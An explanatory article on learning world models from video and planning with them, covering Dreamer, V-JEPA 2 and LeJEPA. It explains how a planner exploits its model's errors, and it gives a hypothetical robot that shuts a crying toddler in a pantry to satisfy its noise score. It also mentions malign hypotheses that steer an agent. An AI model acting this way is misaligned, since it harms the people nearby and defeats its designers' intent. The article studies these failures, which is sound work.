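# Learning world models from raw sensory streams, and keeping plans made with them safe

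## What a world model is and why planning over one can be dangerous

A world model is a learned predictor inside an artificial agent. Given what the agent has observed so far and a possible action, the model predicts what the agent would observe next, or what state its surroundings would be in. The agent can then compare actions before taking any of them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He suggested in 1943, before artificial intelligence was a field, that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there and act more safely as a result.

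Craik's suggestion holds only as far as the model is right about the alternatives it is used to compare. Searching thousands of predicted futures for the best-looking one tends to turn up futures that the model has predicted wrongly, and the system then acts on the wrong prediction in a real kitchen or on a real road.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. For planning, a model's predictions have to depend on the agent's action. A robot can't use a program that only continues a video of a kitchen to compare what happens if it pushes a glass with what happens if it doesn't.

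### A robot in a kitchen

Take a household robot with a camera and a microphone, whose job is to keep a kitchen tidy. Several times a second it receives an observation $o_t$, consisting of a camera frame and a short stretch of sound. It then takes an action $a_t$, such as turning a wheel or closing its gripper. Its history is the whole record up to the present:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

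The robot needs the history because a single frame leaves so much out. A toddler who crawled behind the table two seconds ago is no longer in the picture, but she is still in the kitchen. Since the history keeps growing, the robot compresses it into a latent state, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, write this step as

$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$$

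where $e$ is a neural network and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The predictor proper comes next:

$$p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

A world model is a probability distribution over the next latent state, given the present one and an action. It has to be a distribution because a glass nudged towards the edge of a table may stop or fall. The training data needs no labels because the recordings already contain what came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until its predictions fit the recordings.

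Feeding each predicted state back into the predictor together with a further action, $H$ times over, produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states. A score $r(z,a)$ rates each step of it, for instance with a point for every cup that reaches the dishwasher. The planner is the procedure that searches over candidate action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted total:

$$a^*_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\max_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} r(z_k, a_k)\right]$$

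The robot typically carries out only the first action or two, takes in a new observation and plans again. Zhu defines an agent's objective in much the same way, but takes the expectation over what the real environment does. The planner has no access to that, so it uses $p_\theta$ instead. The dangers discussed below arise from that substitution or from the choice of $r$.

### Writing the model by hand

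Early builders of such systems wrote the model themselves instead of having the system learn it. From 1966 to 1972 the research institute SRI ran Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, and its programmers wrote both the model of the rooms and the routines for finding objects in the picture. They also fitted the rooms to the program. The project's reports, reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), describe the surroundings as "real, but contrived". The team made the blocks and wedges specially and painted them red, grey or white. It chose floor tiles without detectable markings, used light walls and regular overhead lamps to remove nearly all shadows, and ran a dark molding along the wall at floor level.

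Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 as an attempt to write down common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) counted about a million handcrafted axioms over some 100,000 concepts. One of them was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat conceded that such rules hold only by default and that some are wrong during heart surgery, so his team had to attach to each assertion the contexts in which it was true. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu reports that forty years of work took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years and produced 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

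Writing a world model by hand fails in an open world because the rules have endless exceptions. The rule that cups stand upright, for example, fails in the dishwasher and when a child is drinking from one. Programmers have to foresee every such context. They must also write a routine that finds cups in the kitchen robot's camera images, even when a cup is in low morning sun, half hidden by a cereal box, or reflected in the oven door. Shakey's team avoided this second job by painting the robot's surroundings so that objects were easy to detect. The main argument for learning the model instead is that recordings of real kitchens contain many of the exceptions, whether or not anyone has noticed them.

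Replacing explicit rules with a learned latent state makes a system's reasoning harder to audit, though. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, want to combine language models with a system like Cyc, partly because explicit rules let people check every step of the reasoning and where each piece of knowledge came from. A latent state of a thousand unlabelled numbers has no such record.

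### Several accounts of the same kitchen

The recordings are never enough to identify a single model. A hypothesis is one complete candidate account of how the world produces the robot's observations, and each hypothesis has a weight. The prior is the set of weights before the agent uses the data, and the posterior is the set afterwards.

Suppose a hob has a red lamp. Under hypothesis A, the lamp means that the plate is hot. Under hypothesis B, it means only that the hob has power, and the plate is hot about a third of the time. The hypotheses are otherwise identical, and the robot starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. Then water drips on the plate while the lamp is lit, and the microphone picks up a hiss. The probability of that sound was 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the corresponding probability, which gives 0.45 and 0.15, then divides by their total,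 0.60. The posterior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. A second hiss changes these to 0.9 and 0.1.

The remaining uncertainty about whether hypothesis A or B is right is called epistemic uncertainty. More evidence can reduce it, but no amount of evidence removes randomness in the world. Even a robot that was certain of B could not predict whether the next drip would hiss. The difference matters for safety because a robot can respond to epistemic uncertainty by waiting, looking again, or asking someone.

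This arithmetic works only under realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the lamp really stays lit for ten minutes after the plate starts to cool. Neither A nor B is true, yet their weights still add up to one, and with enough data nearly all the weight will usually go to whichever fits less badly. A posterior of 0.99 on A would then mean only that A fit the data better than B. Any list of hypotheses a computer can handle is very unlikely to contain the exact truth about a kitchen with people in it, but proofs about cautious agents often assume realizability.

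### How a well-scored plan goes wrong

The most familiar problem is that the planner often chooses plans the model is wrong about. Wang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle it can no longer see. The latent state loses the obstacle's location, the rollout shows a clear path, and the planner selects it. This is partly bad luck and partly selection, because choosing the plan with the highest predicted score favours plans the model overrates. Suppose every candidate plan has a true score of 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans will then have a predicted score of about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2, so searching more plans with the same model selects a larger error. Long rollouts add to the problem. If each step has an independent 1 per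 cent chance of a serious mistake, a 50-step rollout has about a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one.

High accuracy in testing is weak protection here, because a test set samples ordinary behaviour, while a planner can choose actions outside that range. Quanta Magazine reports a related case in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when they blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random, even though no planner was searching for the model's errors. When a planner settles on actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them, researchers call the result model exploitation.

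Now suppose that the model makes no mistakes about the sensors. The kitchen robot's score rewards a clear floor and low noise, and the toddler is crying in the pantry. A rollout correctly predicts that shutting the pantry door will make the crying fade from the microphone signal. Some pattern among the thousand numbers may correspond to the toddler, but nobody knows which one, and the score does not depend on it. The pattern may not even be there. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs in order to choose safely, so a model trained around reward may drop that variable. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that safety constraints and the limits of acceptable behaviour often sit outside the model. Better prediction of pixels and sound will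 not add them, so someone has to connect the latent state to harm.

The recorded data may also contain no evidence about what an action would do. An unmarked valve sits beside the boiler. Turning it shuts off the gas under one hypothesis and lets gas into the room under another. The hypotheses are otherwise identical, and nobody touched the valve while the robot was recording. Every frame and every sound therefore has the same probability under both, and Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor each time. If the prior was 0.6 to 0.4, the posterior after a million frames is still 0.6 to 0.4. Zou, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, draws the general distinction between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions.

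These problems need different remedies. Recording more data around the plans the planner favours can correct its overoptimism, but would not help in the toddler's case. Only a recording of somebody turning the valve can settle that case. Until then, the decision depends on the prior, which is why some theorists worry about malign hypotheses, which predict well until some chosen moment and then err in a way that steers the agent.

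### Agents without a separate model

One way to try to avoid these problems is to leave out the world model. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots built this way, which ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Their parallel components each connected perception directly to action. Many current systems are similarly model-free. Engineers train a policy, which maps history and goal to action, and include no separate predictor in the design.

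Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for a sufficiently capable agent the predictor is there regardless. Their conditions are fairly strict. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent observes the state in full. The agent follows a deterministic policy that takes goals as input. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, with $n$ greater than 1, or a choice between several such sequences, and on every goal of this kind the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. Anyone who can query the policy can then compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

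$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the pantry latch in a simplified kitchen sometimes sticks. The agent's goal is to try the latch $n$ times and win a bet, made with its first action, on whether the latch will stick at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent bets on the likelier outcome. If we raise $k$ step by step, we can infer the latch's probability of sticking from the value at which the agent switches its bet.

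With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound for an event of probability 0.5 is about 0.07, so the estimate is decent. For an event of probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that there can be rare transitions an agent need not have learned at all, and many of the accidents we most want a model to predict are rare. The theorem also does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their first action. The same paper proves that these agents' policies need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

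The proof shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it, so the arithmetic about searching through errors does not automatically apply. The other two problems are harder to avoid, because a policy can encode accurate dynamics while its training goals ignore the toddler, and its designers now have no separate model to inspect. Richens and colleagues also see an opportunity, since their procedure extracts a model from an agent that nobody can otherwise interpret. In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, it recovered the dynamics with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

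The kitchen robot does not observe the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and randomized policies, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The goals in that proof still refer to the true state, so an agent can reach one without being able to observe that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance on a family of prediction tests, and shows that the agent's memory must then distinguish histories that lead to clearly different results on those tests. But different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, and good performance does not reveal which of them is real.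 A robot that has learned from its camera and microphone could therefore be competent at every chore in the house and still have an incorrect model of the valve.

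## Dreamer: learning to predict video and practising inside the prediction

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from video and then practise inside it. The agent's policy acts in futures the model predicts, and training strengthens the actions that lead to high predicted reward. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of people playing. It took no actions in the game itself until its developers tested it.

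### A memory and a guess

The design goes back to PlaNet, a planning agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet used only camera images to control simulated bodies, such as a walker and a cart that has to swing up a pole. In the cart task, the camera is fixed and the cart can leave the picture, so the model needs memory to keep track of it.

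Hafner and colleagues found that planning worked well only when the latent state had both a deterministic part and a random part. A model that samples its whole state at random at each step has trouble retaining information for long. An entirely deterministic state retains information well but allows only one predicted future, and they note that a planner can easily exploit the inaccuracies of such a model. For example, if a nudged glass falls three times in ten, a model that has to settle on one outcome will probably predict that the glass doesn't fall, and the planner will then ignore that risk in every plan that involves nudging it.

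Their recurrent state-space model (RSSM) therefore splits the latent state $z_t$ into a deterministic memory $m_t$ and a stochastic part $s_t$:

$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{s}_t \sim p_\theta(\hat{s}_t \mid m_t), \qquad s_t \sim q_\theta(s_t \mid m_t, o_t)$$

The memory $m_t$ updates from the previous state and action. The predictor $p$ then estimates the stochastic part $s_t$ before the new frame arrives, and the encoder $q$ infers it from the frame. A decoder reconstructs the frame from $m_t$ and $s_t$, and another network predicts the reward. A rollout has no new frames, so the model uses the predictor's output instead of the encoder's and feeds it back in with the next action.

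Before each step, PlaNet searched for a plan by sampling many action sequences, scoring each by its predicted reward, sampling again around the best ones, and repeating the process. The reward network predicts reward directly from the latent state, so PlaNet could compare thousands of sequences without generating images. It outperformed A3C, a model-free method, with about 200 times less interaction on average. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first Dreamer, which trained a policy on the model's rollouts instead of running a new search at every step.

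### What each term of the loss prevents

The third version, DreamerV3, adds a network that predicts whether the episode will continue, written $c_t$. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train the whole model by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t \left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)\right]$$

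where, with $q$ and $p$ short for the encoder's and the predictor's distributions at step $t$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p_\theta(o_t \mid z_t) - \ln p_\theta(r_t \mid z_t) - \ln p_\theta(c_t \mid z_t)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}[q\,\|\,\text{sg}(p)]\right)$$

The prediction loss is large when the model gave low probability to the recorded frame, reward or continuation. Its frame term keeps the latent state from dropping everything that the reward does not depend on, a fault Wang and colleagues warn of in models trained around reward.

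KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the predictor's distribution is from the encoder's. If the predictor gives a 0.02 probability to a glass falling, and the encoder gives it a probability close to 1 after processing the next frame, the divergence is about $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The sg, for "stop gradient", marks the side that is held fixed during training. The dynamics loss therefore moves the predictor towards the encoder, which prevents rollouts from drifting away from the states that real frames would have produced. The representation loss makes the encoder less likely to store unpredictable details, such as the flicker of a gas flame, by moving it towards the predictor.

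An encoder could satisfy these two losses by giving every frame the same state, which would make prediction trivial but the model useless. To prevent this, Hafner and colleagues put a floor of 1 nat under each loss. When both losses are below the floor, they have no effect, and training concentrates on redrawing the frame and predicting the reward.

This works well across more than 150 tasks, but the choices have side effects that would matter in a kitchen. A toddler's next movement is harder to predict than a cupboard door's, so the representation loss discourages the model from recording it, although the frame term has the opposite effect. The floor also lets rough probabilities persist. If the predictor gives a glass a 50 per cent chance of falling, the divergence is at most about 0.7 nats whether or not it falls, which is below the floor. If nothing else in the frame is surprising, training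 will not correct that guess even if the glass falls nine times in ten.

### Practising in latent space

DreamerV3 trains its policy on rollouts of about 15 steps, each starting from a state the agent really encountered. In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, that is less than a second of play. A further network, the critic, therefore estimates the reward still to come, and the agent combines its estimate $v_t$ with the predicted rewards:

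$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\right), \qquad R_T = v_T$$

Here $\gamma = 0.997$ makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\lambda = 0.95$ sets how much the estimate relies on the rest of the rollout rather than the critic. Training makes an action more likely when $R_t$ is higher than the critic's prediction and less likely when it is lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy trying alternatives.

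DreamerV3 acts by sampling from a policy optimized during training, without looking ahead. It can still be overoptimistic in the way planners are, because training also strengthens actions that the model overrates. An agent trained on the game VizDoom found and exploited errors of this kind. DreamerV3 can partly correct them because it keeps acting in the real environment while it trains. If it tries an overrated action there, the worse-than-predicted result is added to its training data. This is fine in a game, but in a kitchen, getting that data might require an accident.

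### Diamonds, first by playing

Getting a diamond in Minecraft requires collecting or making a chain of twelve items, starting with a log and including three kinds of pickaxe, in a world newly generated for each game. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without human data. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, calls this a first "to our knowledge".

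Finding a diamond at some point in training is a generous criterion, though, because even at the end of training the agents obtained one in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. They were also helped by a list of what they were carrying, single commands for crafting, and a setting that let them break blocks without holding down a key. Their score gave one point per milestone and deducted only 0.01 for each lost heart of health. *Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that its own model was the only one to find diamonds in a comparison that included DreamerV3 and used a smaller budget of 5 million steps.

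### Dreamer 4: diamonds from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tackled a harder version of the problem. They allowed the agent no interaction with the game during training, partly with robots in mind, since a half-trained robot that learns by acting can be unsafe. Their data was 2,541 hours of Minecraft play that contractors had recorded for OpenAI, with every key press and mouse movement and a log of game events. They held back ten per cent for evaluation. The agent saw only the screen, and it had to craft items by moving the mouse through the game's menus as a person does.

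Training had three phases. In the first, a network called a tokenizer learned to compress each frame, about 690,000 colour values, into 8,192 numbers, and to redraw the frame with up to 90 per cent of its patches hidden. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then took the place of the RSSM. It learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions by removing noise. Training mixes a clean code $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and penalizes errors in the restored code $\hat{z}$:

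$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = (0.9\tau + 0.1)\,\|\hat{z} - z\|^2$$

At $\tau = 0$ the input is pure noise, from which a network can learn little more than the average frame, so the weight in front favours cleaner inputs. Predicting the clean code instead of the direction from noise to code prevents small errors from building up over a long rollout. Another loss trains the network to match the result of two small cleaning steps in one large step. It can then generate a frame in 4 passes instead of 64, which is fast enough for a person to play inside the model in real time.

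In the second phase the same transformer learned to predict rewards and imitate the players. Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against overly optimistic predictions. Half of the training clips showed a player completing one of 20 tasks, and the policy imitated only those. The model learned the game's dynamics only from the other half, sampled evenly from all the play, because a model that learns from successes predicts too many of them. The researchers also prevented the model's predictions from depending on the assigned task, because an instruction to mine diamonds could otherwise make diamonds more likely to appear in the predicted video.

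The third phase is the practice. The model generates rollouts from moments in the recordings, and the policy $\pi$ changes so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \frac{0.5}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a \mid z) - \frac{0.5}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a \mid z) + \frac{0.3}{N}\sum \text{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}]$$

$D^+$ contains the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the critic expected, $D^-$ contains those that turned out worse, and $N$ is the total number of steps. The first two terms make the bad actions less likely and the good ones more likely. The last term keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the imitating policy, which limits how far it can move towards behaviour that no player showed. This is Dreamer 4's main protection against exploiting its model, now that real play no longer corrects it. The loss also ignores how much better or worse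 a step turned out than expected. This limits the influence of a single greatly overrated rollout, but it also means that a predicted catastrophe gets no more weight than an outcome slightly worse than expected.

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, starting each one in a random world with no items. A fixed list of 25 sub-tasks guided Dreamer 4 and the other agents in the table. The table's figures are percentages of episodes.

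| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, after practice in the model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The diamond success rate of 0.7 per cent is rough because it is based on only seven successful episodes. The iron pickaxe result is better evidence that practice in the model helped, because its success rate rose from 16.9 to 29 per cent without new data. The diamond rate is hard to compare with DreamerV3's 0.4 per cent because the controls and episode lengths differed.

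### Why the action labels matter

Most video has no record of anyone's key presses or muscle movements. A model that learns from such video learns what usually comes next, and that is an average over whatever the people in it tended to do:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_a p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a)\,\pi_{\text{rec}}(a \mid h_t)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ stands for the habits of the people in the recordings. A planner needs the first factor in the sum, but unlabelled video shows only the total. For example, people in kitchen videos rarely push glasses off tables, so the model learns that a glass near the edge will probably stay on the table. This is a good prediction about people, but a robot can't use it to work out what would happen if it pushed the glass.

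Dreamer 4 learned the effects of actions from surprisingly few labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but supplied actions for only part of it. They scored predictions of 16 frames on a scale where 0 per cent matches a model trained without actions and 100 per cent matches a model trained with all of them. Ten hours of labels gave 53 per cent on pixel accuracy and 75 per cent on structural similarity. A hundred hours, about 4 per cent of the footage, gave 85 and 100 per cent. They also trained a version with actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. In the Nether and the End, which have different blocks and scenery and which the model had seen only in unlabelled video, it still reached 76 per cent on pixel accuracy and 80 per cent on structural similarity.

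These results make web video look much more useful for training robots, but they cover less than a second of predicted video. The agent that found diamonds had labels for the whole dataset, and Hafner and colleagues did not test an agent with only 100 hours of labels.

A model can also ignore the action labels it is given. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a smaller model on 200 simulated tasks, largely following Dreamer 4's recipe. In one failure they describe, the rollout looks fine but hardly changes when the action does. They test for this by shuffling the actions between recordings. If the prediction error barely changes, the model is generating video while making little use of the actions.

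Even a model that uses its labels can get causes wrong. Suppose that people in the recordings touch the hob with a bare hand only when they remember switching it off an hour ago. Dreamer 4's model has a context of 9.6 seconds, so it can't take the switching off into account. Every labelled example of touching the hob ends well, and the model may learn that touching hobs is safe. *OnlineWM* (2026) argues for replacing passive training with active, closed-loop refinement, so that a model's dynamics depend on causes rather than visual correlations, and reports that this improves control through actions. That work draws its action control from simulators, whereas breaking the correlation in a real kitchen would require somebody to touch a hob without knowing whether it was hot.

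*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, a system that reduces the need for labels by using two networks. One generates video of the task going well, and the other works out which action would lead from the present frame to the next. Only the second has to be trained on actions. Ryu, Chen and colleagues report that, when trained offline with labels, Mirror obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4, which would be roughly 5 per cent of episodes. A version without labels or rewards got as far as an iron pickaxe. It learned by trying actions in the game with random noise added, so it gives up the offline training that made Dreamer 4 attractive for robots. Mirror also cannot compare actions before taking them, because it has no network that predicts what a candidate action would lead to.

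### Convincing scenes and usable models

Interactive video generators such as Google's Genie line are the most striking demonstrations in this field. Project Genie, which Google released in January 2026, turns a picture or a line of text into a scene the user can walk around in. Mint reports that it runs for at most 60 seconds before the scene starts to degrade, and that its makers hope such models will give robots practice they can't get in the real world. Mint also notes that video leaves out details such as a broken freezer at the back of a shop and the smell of the fish inside.

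A video model can generate convincing scenes that are still a poor basis for decisions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *World Models*, describe a debate over whether Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a world model. One useful test is whether a person can complete tasks inside the model. Hafner and colleagues gave a player 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall three blocks wide and three high. The player completed 14 inside Dreamer 4's model and 5 inside the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures. The video looks plausible because players who place a few blocks often go on to build something, but the player's actions did not cause those structures to appear.

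They could not run this test on Genie 3, because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so the comparison does not show how well Genie would do. The test in the table above is stricter still, because a policy that had practised in the model had to succeed in the real game. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, likewise says that imagined practice in general still needs evaluation in real or held-out interaction.

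Dreamer 4 has not passed that test outside Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and human operators could steer the imagined robot to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. They trained another model on 100 hours of first-person video from 45 kitchens and showed the footage it generates. Neither experiment ran a policy on a physical robot. DayDreamer, an earlier extension of Dreamer, did train on physical robots, but the robots collected new experience as they learned.

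### What redrawing the frame buys, and what it costs

DreamerV3 learns as well as it does mainly because it is trained to reconstruct video frames. In an experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss. Every frame supplies thousands of values to predict, whereas a reward may come once in several minutes.

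It also makes the predictions inspectable. The decoder turns a latent state into a picture, so an engineer can watch the rollouts a policy practised on and notice if a child has vanished from one. Without a decoder, somebody has to add one. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) did this to TD-MPC2, another world model, in order to view its rollouts. Hansen and Wang found a use for the decoder that needs no human viewer. They decode a predicted state into a picture, encode the picture again, and measure how far the result is from where they started:

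$$u = \|\hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z}))\|$$

Once corrected for the amount of motion in the scene, a large mismatch was a good sign that the rollout had gone wrong. These errors occurred mostly where training data was sparse, and 50 new recordings were enough to adapt the model to an unfamiliar simulated environment.

However, the decoded picture can mislead. When Hansen and Wang showed their model a maze it had never seen, the decoder drew the agent and the goal in the right places but used the walls of a maze from the training data. Someone looking only at the rollout would see a sharp, plausible maze and have no reason to suspect an error. The policy also acts on the latent state, not the picture.

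The main drawback of reconstruction is that the loss treats all pixels alike. A frame in Dreamer 4 has 230,400 pixels, and a paring knife on the far counter might cover 200 of them, so a model that erased the knife would get less than 0.1 per cent of the picture wrong. A curtain stirring across a tenth of the frame counts for more than a hundred times as much as the knife, if the error per pixel is similar. Dreamer 4 adds a measure of perceptual similarity to the pixel error, but neither depends on whether an object can hurt anyone.

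Hafner and colleagues faced a form of this trade-off with DreamerV3. Detailed 3D scenes needed stronger pressure to simplify the latent state than games in which a few pixels decide the outcome. Their floor of 1 nat and small representation loss let one setting work for both, as measured by game scores. Dreamer 4 still gets small things wrong, such as the items in the player's inventory, which are sometimes unclear or change over time.

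*MuDreamer* (2024) removes pixel reconstruction from DreamerV3, and V-JEPA 2 and LeJEPA predict representations instead of pixels. Such models need not use capacity to represent the curtain, but they also lose the training signal, however weak, that the frame loss provided for representing the knife.

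## V-JEPA 2 and LeJEPA: predicting representations instead of pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from video without reconstructing its pixels. An encoder turns the visible part of a clip into a list of numbers, called an encoding. A predictor then estimates the encoding of a part that is hidden or still to come, and training compares this estimate with the actual encoding. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the design in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

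The main attraction of predicting representations is that the encoder can leave out unpredictable and unimportant details, which Dreamer's decoder has to reconstruct. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But an encoder can lower its loss by leaving out anything that is hard to predict, even if it is important, and in the extreme case it leaves out everything.

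### Why encodings collapse

Write $E$ for the encoder, $P$ for the predictor, $x$ for the visible part of a clip and $y$ for the hidden part. The simplest loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|P(E(x)) - E(y)\|^2$$

Suppose the encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every input, and the predictor always returns $c$. The loss is then $\|c - c\|^2 = 0$, the lowest possible value, even though a tidy kitchen and a kitchen on fire have the same encoding. Training can also drift toward this solution gradually, because halving every encoding and every prediction cuts the loss to a quarter without teaching the model anything.

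*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse and distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which encodings still vary, but only in a few directions. Dimensional collapse is probably harder to notice, since the model can still do well on tasks that depend on those directions. Reconstruction models avoid complete collapse because a decoder can't reconstruct many different frames from one constant vector.

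V-JEPA 2 tries to prevent collapse by computing the target with a second, slower copy of the encoder:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \text{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\|_1, \qquad \bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$$

Here $\Delta_y$ specifies for the predictor which patches of the video are missing, and sg marks the side that training holds fixed, as in Dreamer's loss. The copy's parameters $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the encoder's, with $m$ slightly below 1. A training step can therefore improve the prediction but can't directly make the target easier to predict.

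This works in practice, but a constant encoder would still have zero loss once the copy caught up with it. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues point out in *LeVJEPA* (2026) that there is no analytical guarantee against this. Balestriero and LeCun compare designing such safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole".

*Rethinking JEPA* (2025) argues that a simpler method is enough. It first trains a target encoder by reconstructing pixels, then freezes it and trains a second encoder to predict the frozen encoder's output. The frozen encoder gives different videos different encodings, so predicting the same encoding for every video would be wrong for most of them. The paper reports better accuracy than V-JEPA-style training for the same amount of computation. However, the first stage brings back pixel reconstruction, which JEPAs were supposed to replace.

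LeJEPA instead adds a term to the loss that makes collapse expensive. The term, SIGReg, is small when the encodings of a batch of inputs form a round cloud, meaning a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Checking the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks $M$ random directions $a_m$ and looks at the $n$ encodings $z_i$ along one direction at a time. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the encodings are standard normal along every direction, the whole cloud has the required shape. In the version that Kuhn and colleagues use, the penalty compares two Fourier transforms, that of the batch along direction $a_m$ and that of a standard normal distribution:

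$$\hat\varphi_m(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(\mathrm{i}\,t\, a_m^\top z_i), \qquad \varphi(t) = \exp(-t^2/2)$$

The penalty is the weighted squared gap between them, averaged over the directions:

$$\text{SIGReg} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\int \varphi(t)\,\big|\hat\varphi_m(t) - \varphi(t)\big|^2\,dt$$

If every encoding is zero, $\hat\varphi_m(t)$ equals 1 for all $t$, and the penalty is about 0.41. For a batch of 256 encodings drawn from a normal distribution, the penalty averages about 0.004.

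Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because they proved that it minimizes the worst-case error of simple predictors later trained on the encodings for tasks not known in advance. Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that SIGReg does not reach its target in practice and that the target is too strict, since it conflicts with the prediction term. Their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on the ImageNet-1k image dataset with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

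### From internet video to a robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the most thorough attempt so far to plan with a JEPA on physical robots. Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video and a million still images. Because this data had no action labels, the model could predict representations of missing patches but could not compare actions.

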